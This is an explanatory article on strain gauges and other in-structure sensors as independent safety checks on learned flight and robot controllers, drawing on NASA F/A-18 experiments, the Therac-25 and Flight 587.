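# Sensors inside actuators and structures as an independent safety check on learned controllers

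## How a sensor in the structure can check a controller

A learned controller is a trained program, usually a neural network, whose output commands a physical machine, such as the motor in a robot's elbow, a valve in a chemical plant or a control surface on an aircraft. Its behaviour comes from training, so engineers can't determine it just by reading the code, and tests cover only the situations that testers thought of or happened to sample. Engineers can still get some protection by monitoring the machine instead of the program. An in-structure sensor sits inside an actuator (the device that turns a command into movement) or a load-bearing part, and measures strain, force, torque, vibration or displacement. A sensor with its own wiring and logic might stop a dangerous command even when the controller's software is badly wrong. Engineers disagree about how much protection this adds, and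 much of the disagreement is about how separate from the controller the sensor has to be to count as independent.

Aircraft are the clearest cases, because people have been flying neural networks for more than twenty-five years. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, trace the history to a NASA and Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15. Those early networks only assisted a conventional controller, though the ones flown from 2006 kept adjusting themselves in flight. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* reports what its author understands to be the first flight demonstration of automatic control by online reinforcement learning, on an aircraft in the European certification class for large aeroplanes. This method keeps adjusting the controller to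 lower a running penalty. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16, with a pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch.

### One aileron and one strain gauge

In one example, a neural network commands an aileron, the hinged panel near the wingtip that rolls an aircraft. The network runs on a flight computer and uses airspeed, attitude and roll rate to compute a deflection angle many times a second. A data bus carries each angle to the actuator's electronics, which open a hydraulic valve. Oil then pushes a piston, which moves a metal arm that turns the aileron. The computers, software and links that carry the command to the actuator make up the command path.

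Emami and colleagues call this direct neural control. The network produces the command u when the aircraft's motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the aircraft's state. In indirect control, the network estimates the unknown functions f and g, and a conventional formula computes u from them. Under both methods, the network's errors affect the command sent to the valve.

The air pushes back on the deflected aileron. The resulting torque about the hinge, the hinge moment, bends the actuator arm very slightly, and a strain gauge glued to the arm converts the bending into a change of voltage. Between that voltage and a stopped aileron lies a whole chain of parts, which together form a channel:

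- The transducer is the gauge itself, a foil grid whose electrical resistance changes as the metal under it stretches. No line of the controller's code can alter that property, though a designer may well feed the same gauge to the controller as an input.
- Signal conditioning supplies the gauge with a steady voltage and amplifies what comes back. There is not much to amplify: four foil gauges wired as a bridge, on a five-volt supply, give about ten millivolts when the metal stretches by one part in a thousand. If the amplifier and the flight computer draw on one power supply, one fault can disturb both.
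- A converter turns the voltage into a number. One chip commonly does this for many signals, some of which the controller may need.
- Firmware, a small program stored in the device, turns the number into a load. It needs an equation for that, and the equation has to come from somewhere. Lokos, Olney and colleagues (2002), in *Strain-Gage Loads Calibration Testing of the Active Aeroelastic Wing F/A-18 Airplane*, describe how NASA got its equations, by applying known loads to the aircraft and recording the strains.
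- Decision logic compares the load with a limit. It may run on its own processor or as one more task on the flight computer.
- Something then has to act: a valve that cuts hydraulic pressure, a brake, a switch that gives the aileron to another controller. If the stop signal travels over the data bus that carries the commands, a jammed bus blocks both.

A designer can separate every one of these links from the controller, or share every one of them with it, the gauge included.

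NASA has built something close to this example. Miller and Goodrick, in *Optimal Control Allocation with Load Sensor Feedback for Active Load Suppression*, describe an F/A-18 testbed with four strain bridges on its aileron control arms, two per aileron. Software compares the two readings from each aileron and averages them if they agree. If they go on disagreeing, it compares each with a model's prediction and keeps the closer one. If the surviving value lies outside a valid range, the software treats both sensors as failed, disengages the experimental control law and returns the aircraft to its production controller. (The gauges in this experiment also fed the control law, which is a different use of them.)

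When the two gauges disagree, the model breaks the tie by predicting hinge moment from angle of attack, aileron position, roll rate and dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air, which grows with the square of airspeed). Those inputs come from the aircraft's other sensors, which the flight controls also use. So even if the gauges were used only for checking, choosing between them would still depend on sensors shared with the flight controls.

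Even with separate wiring, a load check can only check load. Hinge moment in that model scales with dynamic pressure, so at half the airspeed the same deflection produces roughly a quarter of the moment. A network could therefore roll the aircraft hard on a slow landing approach and fly it into the ground while the load on the arm stayed well within its limit. High loads can also occur without bad commands, and the gauge measures only the size of a load, not its cause. At high angles of attack, Miller and Goodrick found sharp peaks that appeared at the same moments in both gauges on a wing. They concluded that the peaks came from turbulent air shaking the aileron and were not just electrical noise.

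### The monitor and the fallback

Engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance. A monitor checks an untrusted controller while it runs and switches control to a trusted fallback when a measurement or command goes out of bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)*, a tutorial, describes runtime assurance as a separately designed filter between the controller and the machine. In the version known as Simplex, the filter switches from the main controller to a backup. Other filters keep using the main controller and change its commands only as much as the safety limits require.

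The fallback controller usually performs worse than the learned one, but it is simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking and a safe hover as examples of this trade-off. The paper describes the result as a separation of capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but has the authority to carry them out only while the monitor's conditions hold. It also notes that some safety properties are hard to monitor because they depend on physical states that can't be observed during operation. The load inside a structure is one of those states unless a gauge is installed to measure it.

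A safety monitor does not need a structural sensor. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) describes tests of a neural network on NASA's F-15 and mentions no structural sensor in this role. The network ran on a research processor with no backup, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical processor. This caution seems reasonable in hindsight, because when one half of the horizontal tail was deliberately frozen, the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but also introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll when the pilot tried to correct.

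The fallback can be the hardest part to provide. The F/A-18 could switch from the experimental controller to a proven production one, but Miller and Goodrick say that further research must determine how to use their method on a machine without such a backup. Cutting the power is not a workable fallback for a legged robot halfway through a step or an aircraft that is unstable without active control.

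### What the sensors measure and what they miss

In-structure sensors differ mainly in where they sit between the electricity that drives a movement and the load that results. Motor current lies furthest upstream. In an electric actuator the torque is nearly proportional to the current, and every motor drive measures current already, so the estimate costs almost nothing. It is also the least separate of all these measurements, because the drive uses the same reading to regulate the motor. Friction in the gearbox hides small outside loads, and if a linkage breaks further along, the current indicates only that the motor has little to push against. (The hydraulic aileron has no motor; the nearest equivalent is the pressure difference across the piston.)

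A joint torque sensor in a robot arm is typically a spoked metal ring with strain gauges on the spokes, and it twists slightly as the joint turns the next segment. Because the sensor sits past the gearbox, it registers a person leaning on the forearm, a load that may not show up in the motor current. It doesn't detect a push whose line of force passes through the joint's axis, because such a push produces no torque about that axis.

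Strain gauges can go on almost any part, and they give a steady reading under a steady load. *Strain Gage Load Calibration of the Wing Interface Fittings* describes flight tests of an experimental flexible flap in which gauges served purely as a safety check. They were mounted on the fittings between flap and wing, four fittings to a side, and supplied loads in real time so that the wing stayed within its structural limits. But a gauge measures strain only in the material beneath it, so a crack a few inches away may leave the reading unchanged. Temperature also shifts the reading, and a gauge that slips out of line while a composite part cures around it will read a few per cent low until it is calibrated.

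Optical fibre gratings also measure strain, but with light. A laser writes a fine periodic pattern into the glass, which reflects one narrow wavelength, and stretching the fibre shifts that wavelength. Electrical interference does not affect the gratings, and a single fibre can carry dozens of them along a wing. Temperature also shifts the wavelength, with one degree Celsius having about the same effect as a strain of eight or nine millionths, so the measurement has to be corrected for temperature. All the gratings on a fibre also depend on one optical instrument at its end, and if the fibre breaks, the instrument can no longer read the gratings beyond the break.

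Piezoelectric patches produce an electric charge when strained. They are light, respond quickly and measure vibration very well, but the charge leaks away, so the signal from a constant load fades. This is a problem for detecting what aircraft engineers call a hardover, an erroneous command that drives an actuator rapidly towards its limit and holds it there. A patch would register the aileron's initial movement, but its signal would drift back towards zero while the aileron stayed jammed at full deflection.

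Two research structures show how extensively designers can build in this kind of sensing, and the limits of keeping it separate from the controller. *A Stochastic Global Identification Framework for Aerospace Vehicles* (Kopsaftopoulos, Nardari and colleagues, 2018) describes a composite wing, 0.86 metres from root to tip, with 148 sensors between the layers of its upper skin: 32 piezoelectric discs, 24 strain gauges and 92 temperature detectors. The researchers tested the wing in a wind tunnel at every combination of 19 angles of attack and 14 airspeeds, 266 tests in all, and fitted a single statistical model to its vibration across all of them. They wanted the wing's own signals to give early warning of stall and of flutter, a self-feeding vibration that can destroy a structure.

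This approach has two weaknesses as a check on a controller. First, the model assumes that flight conditions hold steady while the data are collected. Kopsaftopoulos and colleagues say that it cannot accurately represent aggressive manoeuvring, which is roughly what a runaway command would produce. Second, the vibration signals in these tests all passed through one data-acquisition module with eight converter channels. That is sensible for a laboratory experiment, but one fault in the module could corrupt every vibration signal at once, so the 148 sensors are far from being 148 independent safety channels.

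*Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages* (Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram, 2026) describes a 128-milligram flapping-wing robot fitted with piezoelectric films 12 micrometres thick. One film, on the actuator, tracks the wing's stroke (its sweep back and forth). Another, on the flexible hinge at the wing's leading edge, tracks pitch (the wing's twist). Pitch is more interesting for a safety check because no command sets it directly. It depends on the hinge, the air and the wing's inertia, so the same drive signal can produce a different pitch after wear or contact.

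Compared with high-speed camera measurements, the sensor readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.44 degrees in stroke amplitude and 2.44 degrees in pitch amplitude. The pitch figure applies only between about 110 and 190 beats per second; from 60 to 200, the error rises to 4.04 degrees. The sensors were apparently calibrated on the same runs used to measure these errors, so the errors are probably near the lowest possible with these films. Both sensors also lagged the true motion. The lag was consistent, and correcting for it reduced the average moment-by-moment pitch error from 8.20 to 4.44 degrees.

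Hedrick and colleagues then fixed an obstacle above the wing so that the wing struck it on every beat. The pitch signal, measured across the frequency spectrum, deviated from a pure sine wave by 3.23 degrees, compared with 0.53 degrees without the obstacle. They suggest that a controller could react when the deviation reaches about one degree. Such a monitor would be small, but nobody has yet connected it to anything that acts on its output. The actuator's film is electrically isolated from the drive and has its own two wires and amplifier, but the same computer sends the drive signal and reads the film.

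### Three meanings of independence

Calling the aileron's gauge an independent check could mean any of three things. The simplest is that its hardware is separate. The gauge has its own amplifier, converter, processor and power supply, and its channel shares no components with the command path. An inspector can confirm this from the drawings, but the two processors may still run the same code.

Separately written software is meant to close that gap. Different people write the monitor and the controller, perhaps in different languages, and share no code. But both teams may still rely on the same document. If they take the arm's maximum load from the same table and that figure is too high, both programs will accept the same excessive load on the same flight.

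In the strict, statistical sense, two channels are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Only then can an engineer multiply their two small failure probabilities to get the much smaller probability that both fail. Drawings and code reviews cannot establish this independence, because channels that share no parts or code can still fail from the same cause. For example, ice that stiffens the aileron's hinge might push the network into conditions absent from its training and also throw off the gauge's calibration.

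People disagree about how much the gauge adds to safety. Some hold that a physical measurement is truly independent, because no error in the controller's code can change what the gauge reads for a given load. Others think the gauge improves safety more as an input to the control law than as a separate cut-off, because the controller can then shift work to other surfaces before a part overloads. Critics of both views argue that separate channels still fail together, since they share specifications, surroundings and their designers' misunderstandings. A further objection is that redundancy built for faults does not withstand manipulation. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack (2026)* explains that the known guarantees assume the monitor's error is either zero or random, so they don't cover distortion by an adversary.

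## The view that physical measurement is independent of the controller's software

A metal arm breaks when the load on it exceeds its strength, whatever caused the load. The network controlling it may have learned something false in training, a bit may have flipped in the flight computer's memory, or a technician may have installed the wrong version of the software. The same load bends the arm by the same amount in each case, and a working gauge gives the same reading. An engineer who sets a limit on the load therefore doesn't need a list of the ways the software could fail. This is the main attraction of a physical check on a learned controller, because nobody has such a list for a neural network.

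The gauge runs none of the controller's code. An amplifier, a comparator (a circuit that switches when one voltage exceeds another) and a relay are enough to complete its channel and cut the power at a fixed load, without any software.

A limit like this is easy to verify. A technician can load the arm a little more at a time, note the load at which the relay opens, and repeat the test every year. Nobody can test a network that flies an aircraft this thoroughly. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, say that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They take the figure from work on self-driving cars, so it is a rough guide at best for aircraft, but the gap between that and an afternoon with some weights is enormous. (The afternoon only verifies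 that the trip works. Whether the engineer chose the right limit is another matter.)

### Hoists and turbines

Engineers protected machines this way long before learned controllers existed. An electric crane has a limit switch, which disconnects the drive motor if the load rises above a certain point, according to safety training from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. OSHA (2003), the US workplace safety regulator, requires operators to test the upper switch at the start of every shift by inching the block into the limit with no load on the hook. It also forbids them to use that switch as an operating control, presumably because an operator who relies on it to end every lift has no backup if it sticks. When a gauge used as a safety check also feeds the control law, as on NASA's F/A-18, control improves but the check is less independent.

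Crane standards also cover what the switch measures. Some hoists track the height of the hook by counting turns of the rope drum. Overhead Lifting's *Understanding Operational and Over Travel Upper Limit Switch Requirements* explains that these hoists need an additional upper limit switch that doesn't depend on drum turns. A lever that the rising hook block strikes would meet this requirement, since it stays in the right place even if the rope winds badly, which may make the count wrong.

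Steam turbines need faster protection because a grid fault can suddenly remove the electrical load that resists the shaft's rotation, causing the turbine to speed up. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, warns that turbines can disintegrate above their normal speed and throw out fragments, so the plant has to shut off the steam very quickly. In the traditional trip device, weights held by springs move outwards as the shaft speeds up and, at a set speed, release the mechanism that closes the steam valves. *7.3 Main Turbine, MSR, and EHC*, a technical description of a plant's turbine, describes the plant's mechanical-hydraulic trip system as completely independent of the electronic control system.

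EPRI also calls the weights and springs obsolete, and its report is a guide to replacing them, though most plants still used them when it was written. A trip can evidently be separate from the controller without being mechanical. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, does not rely on separation alone. In its *Standard Review Plan*, it looks for redundant protection and regular inspection and testing of the valves, which must close for the trip to work.

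### What happened when the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The best evidence for this view comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from which the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had removed most of the hardware protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed six people. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times greater, because the equipment that turned the beam into X-rays and spread them out absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, and if it was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

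The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which prevent operation unless the parts are in place, and independent circuits that monitored beam scanning. In the Therac-25, AECL gave most of these jobs to software. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes a 1983 safety analysis in which AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The analysis apparently left out software errors, and the company's report did not justify the number.

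*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two of the software faults. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed edits that the operator finished within that time. A fast typist could therefore start the beam with some settings from one mode and some from the other. The patient was due to receive 180 rads but, according to simulations after the accident, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later.

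The same bug was in the Therac-20's software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to students editing the settings in unusual ways, and then to the bug from Tyler. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was just a nuisance. This comparison is unusually clean for an accident investigation, though the two machines differed in other ways too.

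The second fault was unrelated to the first. During set-up, the software added one to a counter on each pass through a routine, and a value of zero meant it could skip checking the turntable. The counter's maximum was 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, an operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero. The beam came on at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient, who may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Fixing the Tyler bug would not have fixed this one. A switch that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in place would have worked even if nobody knew about either bug.

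AECL eventually added such hardware. One new circuit, independent of the software, compared the signal from the ion chambers, which measure the beam, with a fixed threshold and shut the beam down after a single high pulse. Previously the machine had needed three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* explains why AECL added the interlocks. Inspectors found no faulty path through the code for scanning and energy selection, but the code was so complex that they could not be very confident in it.

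The new circuit read the same ion chambers as the software, so it was not perfectly separate. Those chambers had saturated at Tyler, and at Yakima the turntable was in a position that leaves no chamber in the beam. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration still insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, which seems wise. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) finds that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain.

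### The limit test and the residual test

AECL's circuit used a limit test. The monitor trips when |y| > L, where y is the measured load and L is a fixed bound. The test needs only these two values, and neither comes from the controller.

A limit test can miss many faults because L has to be higher than any load the machine meets in normal work. Suppose an aileron arm has a limit of 10 kilonewtons (all the numbers here are invented). The aircraft is flying slowly and the network commands five degrees of deflection, which should put 2 kilonewtons on the arm, but the gauge reads 5. Something is wrong, perhaps a sticking valve that has let the aileron travel too far, but the limit test does not trip because the load is still below 10 kilonewtons.

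A residual test would catch this fault. It computes

r = y − ŷ(u, x)

where u is the command, x is the aircraft's state and ŷ(u, x) is the load that a model predicts from them. The monitor raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold. Here r is 3 kilonewtons, and with a threshold of 1 the alarm sounds.

The extra sensitivity makes the monitor less independent. The monitor needs a model, which someone has to build and keep accurate as the aircraft ages. Like the tie-breaking model on NASA's F/A-18, it needs x from sensors that it shares with the flight controls. It also needs a copy of u from the command path. If a fault corrupts the command before the monitor and the actuator receive it, the prediction shifts with the error and r stays small.

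A residual test of this kind has a more basic problem as a check on a learned controller, because it tests only whether the machine carried out the command, not whether the command was a good one. Suppose the network commands twenty degrees when five would be right, and the actuator moves the aileron to exactly twenty. The model predicts the load for twenty degrees, the gauge measures roughly that load, and r is close to zero. The limit test is much cruder, but it will still trip on a bad command if the load gets high enough.

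Momtaz and Chatterjee, in *Diagnosis and Compensation of Control Program, Sensor and Actuator Failures*, built fault checks for a quadcopter. Small neural networks learned to predict its sensor readings, motor speeds and commands from recent history, and a large gap between prediction and measurement counted as a fault. At the setting they chose, the checks detected at least 80 per cent of faults and raised false alarms in at most 10 per cent of fault-free trials. A false-alarm rate near 10 per cent would be impractical if every alarm stopped the machine, but their system responds by substituting predicted values or retuning the controller. The checks and corrections run on the same hardware that flies the quadcopter.

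One of their checks examines the commands by predicting the next command from the current one and the destination. When they flipped bits in a conventional controller's commands, the check detected the change. But a check that learns a controller's normal behavior will accept that behavior even if it is wrong.

### Monitors built from the network's own weights

Much recent work on monitoring neural controllers relies on detailed knowledge of the controller, which is nearly the opposite of relying on a gauge. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses an interval observer, a program that calculates upper and lower bounds on quantities it can't measure exactly. The observer starts with a range that must contain the system's current state. It uses this to work out the range of inputs the network could be receiving, then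 solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest and largest commands the network could produce. It also bounds the nonlinear part of the system's equations, such as air drag. It then combines these bounds with the latest measurements to calculate a range for the next state, and repeats the cycle.

The monitor uses the ranges in three ways:

- If the whole range for the state lies inside the safe region, the system is safe. If part of it lies outside, the result is undecided, because the range may simply be too wide.
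- If the command that reaches the system lies outside the range the network could have produced, there is a fault in the actuator or a sensor.
- If a measurement lies outside its predicted range, there is a fault even when the command looks normal.

Lan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a small network keeps one car a safe distance behind another. They gave the monitor a position for the lead car that was wrong by up to five metres. The network's command changed so little that the command check missed the fault, but the check on the measured gap between the cars found it. The calculations took 6 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for the 100-millisecond control cycle.

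The guarantee holds only if the equations are right and the disturbances and sensor noise stay within bounds the designer set beforehand. The method also needs every weight in the network, so if a controller kept learning in flight, its monitor would need constant updates. The command check compares the network's commands with bounds calculated from the same network, so a badly trained network always passes it. Only the check on the state can reveal that those commands are leading to an unsafe state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, calculate their bounds differently but also need the system's equations and the network's weights. They tested their method in a simulation of a vehicle's lateral control.

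Unlike a strain gauge, these monitors can warn one step ahead that the system may leave the safe region. But they are much less useful to someone who distrusts the model or doesn't have its weights.

### Several monitors on one aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues analyze a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The network has three safeguards. A runtime assurance filter changes its commands when they would bring the aircraft too close together or take them out of the permitted airspace. An envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on load factor (how many times its own weight the wings are supporting) and angle of attack, or the structural limits of its surfaces. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

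The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe as "completely independent of the primary control structure" is separate from the network's code but depends on the same information about where the aircraft are. Their diagram shows a single set of position reports going to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot, and they list the loss of GPS among the events that could lead to a collision. The safety pilot, who is supposed to keep the lead aircraft in sight, has the only source of position information that doesn't come through those reports.

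The collision check computes the distance between the two aircraft and subtracts the minimum safe separation. It does not use load, and an aircraft can close on its neighbour in smooth flight at one g without exceeding a structural limit.

### A proposed unit between controller and motor

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, proposes putting a small hardware unit called Sentinel between a robot's controller and its actuators. The unit would enforce caps on velocity, acceleration, effort and position, whatever the upstream software requested. A prototype exists, and the post includes a request for funding to reach a first public milestone, but it reports no test results.

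Its author thinks the hardware is ordinary and cares more about proof. A machine-readable file would state the limits and how the robot should stop. A shared set of tests would then send the unit forbidden commands and malformed data to check whether it still enforced the limits or froze. Each test would record the results, including the unit's response time, so that another laboratory could repeat the test and check them. This seems useful even for people who would build the unit differently, since a claim that a cut-off is independent is worth little if nobody else can test it.

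Unlike a load check, the unit as described sits in the command path, and the post mentions no load sensor. Capping the effort a controller may request limits force, but it won't reveal that a gearbox has jammed or that the arm is already pressing on something. The post's author also wonders whether this layer matters much compared with mistakes in perception and planning, and whether needless stops would tempt people to bypass the unit. The second worry applies to every monitor in this section.

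### Load does not reveal purpose

The main objection to this approach is that a harmful command and a harmless one can produce the same load. When a robot arm swings through empty air towards a shelf, the torque at its joints depends on the arm's weight, its acceleration and friction. If a person steps in front of the shelf, none of these changes until the arm hits the person. Until then, the load is ordinary and matches the prediction, so neither the limit test nor the residual test detects the danger. Similarly, a hoist's upper limit switch stops the hook from rising too far but does not stop an operator from lowering a crate onto someone's foot.

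Defenders of physical checks reply that the sensor is there to limit the damage, and that another part of the system should judge the purpose of a movement. Once the arm touches the person, the torque rises and the monitor can cut the power, so the arm can't keep pushing at full strength. A speed cap makes the initial impact less severe, because the arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy.

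This reply is correct, but the bound may be loose, because a limit high enough to let the arm lift heavy boxes may also let it hurt someone.

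## The view that structural sensors do more for safety inside the control law

A separate check can only interrupt the controller, by cutting the power, freezing a control surface or bringing in a fallback. Until it trips, it does nothing to keep the load down. Some engineers would rather send the load measurement to the controller. If one part is nearing its limit, the controller can reduce the load on it and get the same movement from other parts. The machine then keeps working and may never reach the point where a monitor has to stop it.

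### Flight 587

Miller and Goodrick cite the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 as motivation for their F/A-18 experiment. On 12 November 2001, the Airbus A300-600 took off from New York and flew into the wake of a Boeing 747. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard five times in about seven seconds, alternating between left and right. The tail fin broke off and the aircraft crashed into a residential area, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

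*In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, found nothing wrong with the fin. It broke at about twice its design limit load, the largest load expected in service, while certification rules require it to withstand only 1.5 times that load. In the investigators' simulation, the wake alone never turned the nose more than 2.5 degrees away from the direction of travel, but that angle was 11 to 12 degrees when the fin began to break.

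The A300 had a device that reduces rudder travel as airspeed rises. But the load on the fin depends on how far sideways the aircraft is flying as well as on the rudder's angle, so limiting the angle does not by itself limit the load. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2011), describes another incident in which the accelerations during recovery from a stall were so high that the device could not limit the rudder properly. Frost, Taylor and Bodson, in *Investigation of Optimal Control Allocation for Gust Load Alleviation in Flight Control*, point out that limits on the position and speed of control surfaces are generally not enough to keep structural loads within bounds. Pilots could not be relied on to limit the load either. The FAA's *AA587 findings* (2022) include a widespread misunderstanding among pilots about how well the structure can take full or abrupt control movements below the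 published manoeuvring speed.

This all supports measuring load, but it doesn't settle where the measurement should go. Since the wake alone was mild, almost anything that stopped the pedal movements would probably have saved the aircraft, including a crude cut-off. The case for putting the measurement in the control law is stronger when the pilot needs the rudder, for example after an engine fails on one side. A cut-off might then take the rudder away, whereas a controller that receives the fin's load could give as much rudder as the fin can stand.

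The FAA faced a version of this problem when it chose a remedy. It first proposed a design change, such as a unit to limit pedal travel. A member of the public suggested fixing a pointed cone to each pedal so that pushing hard would hurt the pilot's foot. The FAA (2012) rejected this, partly because pilots sometimes need to push the pedals hard and fast. It had concluded that training alone was inadequate, but it eventually accepted training combined with Airbus's cheaper alternative to the travel limiter, a light and an audible warning to stop rudder inputs. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* requires a similar audible warning on some A330s and A340s. A warning leaves the pilot with full use of the rudder, but it works only if a person at the controls can respond within a second or two.

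### The load term in NASA's control law

The software in the F/A-18 experiment could move ten surfaces: a pair each of ailerons, rudders, horizontal tail halves, leading-edge flaps and trailing-edge flaps. The aircraft has only three rotations to control (roll, pitch and yaw), so many combinations of surface positions give the same motion. Software called a control allocator chooses among them. Miller and Goodrick's allocator picks the list of positions, u, that minimises a cost J:

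J = ‖Bu − a_d‖² + ε‖H(u − u_p)‖² + γ‖M + L(u − u_m)‖²ⁿ

The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

- ‖Bu − a_d‖² penalises failure to follow the pilot. The matrix B converts surface positions into angular acceleration, and a_d is the acceleration that the surfaces must supply to produce the motion the pilot requested. (The software scales both by the pressure of the oncoming air.)
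- ε‖H(u − u_p)‖² draws the surfaces back towards their preferred resting positions, u_p, and H sets how strongly it pulls on each one. The weight ε was 0.0001 in the configuration that did best in simulation, so this term matters mainly when the pilot is asking for little and the loads are low.
- γ‖M + L(u − u_m)‖²ⁿ penalises load. M holds the hinge moments that the gauges measure, and u_m holds the current surface positions. L gives the change in load for each degree of movement, so M + L(u − u_m) predicts the load at the new positions. The software divides each load by its limit, so a value of 1 means that the load is exactly at the limit. The weight γ sets the importance of the whole term and n sets its steepness.

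The exponent sets how sharply the term rises near the load limit. With n = 20 and a single loaded aileron, and ignoring γ, the term equals 0.5⁴⁰, or about a trillionth, at half the limit. It is about 0.0001 at 80 per cent of the limit and about 45 at 110 per cent, so it is close to zero at ordinary loads and dominates near the limit. With n = 4 it is already 0.17 at 80 per cent, so the controller starts holding back the ailerons at lower loads and the aircraft rolls more slowly.

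Miller and Goodrick call this a practical hard constraint, but it is still a penalty, and a load can exceed the limit if the measurement arrives late or L is wrong. Their simulator delayed the strain signals by about 30 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 on the aircraft, and adding another 32 milliseconds made the load overshoot and oscillate.

### What happened in flight

NASA flew the experiment three times, with a different test pilot each time. The hinge-moment limit could change during a flight, from 16,000 inch-pounds (about 1,800 newton-metres) down to 5,000. These limits were artificially low. The aircraft stayed in a gentle part of its flight envelope, where the ailerons could not get near their real limit and the largest moment on earlier flights had been 15,000 inch-pounds. The experiment therefore tested only whether software could keep a load below a chosen value.

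Miller and Goodrick report that the measured hinge moments stayed below the set limit at all times. During a 360-degree roll, the controller shifted work from the ailerons to other surfaces, and the aircraft kept its peak roll rate. Tighter limits made the roll response somewhat weaker and slower, but a steep load term delayed this effect.

Precise flying suffered more. The pilots chased another aircraft through a 2-g turn and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. They rated catching the target about the same as with the baseline controller, but often gave worse ratings for keeping an aiming dot on the target while it rolled. With the aircraft heavy, one pilot's rating went from 3 with the baseline to 5 at the 16,000 inch-pound limit, and to 6 at the 7,000 and 5,000 limits. Another pilot, also in a heavy aircraft, gave 3, 3, 5 and 4 for the same four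 cases. A 6 still counts as adequate, and Miller and Goodrick conclude that the experiment met all its objectives. However, their plan had allowed ratings to worsen by only one point, and the first pilot's worsened by as many as three.

They trace the problem to a feedback loop during the turn. The aircraft lost speed, so it had to fly at a higher angle of attack, which put more load on the ailerons. The controller retracted the ailerons to relieve them, and this raised the angle of attack further.

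The cost function probably made matters worse. It adds the squares of both ailerons' loads before applying the exponent, and in a turn both loads rise together. Two ailerons at 80 per cent of their limits get the same penalty as one aileron at 113 per cent. With n = 20, that is about a million times the penalty for one aileron at 80 per cent. Miller and Goodrick say that the load term became active too early in such manoeuvres and that the individual load signals need further shaping.

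The other problem was vibration. When an aileron moves, it shakes the structure, the gauge reads the shaking as load, and the controller moves the aileron again. Miller and Goodrick deliberately flew some configurations without a filter on the strain signals to see whether this would happen. Their analysis, which used flight data, predicted an unstable oscillation at about 21 cycles per second with n = 4 and a limit of 10,000 inch-pounds. In flight, an oscillation began to grow at about 20 cycles per second when the crew switched that limit on. It stopped growing once the ailerons reached their maximum speed.

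The close match is reassuring because it suggests that engineers can find such instabilities with standard methods. The team had also judged beforehand that any oscillation would be harmless in this gentle flight envelope, which would not be true of every aircraft. The team had a 5-cycle-per-second filter ready to suppress the oscillation, but filtering also hides some of the real load that turbulent air causes.

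A gauge that only feeds a cut-off can trip the cut-off needlessly, but it can't cause this kind of oscillation, because its reading doesn't move the aileron.

### From a fixed control law to a learned one

NASA's control law was fixed and did not learn, unlike the neural networks on the agency's F-15. Engineers wrote the law's equations and tuned its weights in simulation, so the flights are only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

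How well the result carries over probably depends on which part of the control system is learned. If a network replaced the pilot and requested motions, a fixed allocator could still convert each request into surface positions. The load term would then work as it did on the F/A-18, whatever the network requested. If the network instead commanded the surfaces directly and received the strain readings as extra inputs, no equation would enforce the limit. The network may learn in training to keep loads down, but engineers would have to test for this like any other learned behaviour.

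*ANN-Based Flight Control Using Distributed Sensors on Fixed Wing UAVs*, a paper on neural networks on small drones, describes force and strain measurement for flight control as less well investigated than airflow sensing. It also says that early work has shown potential for faster responses.

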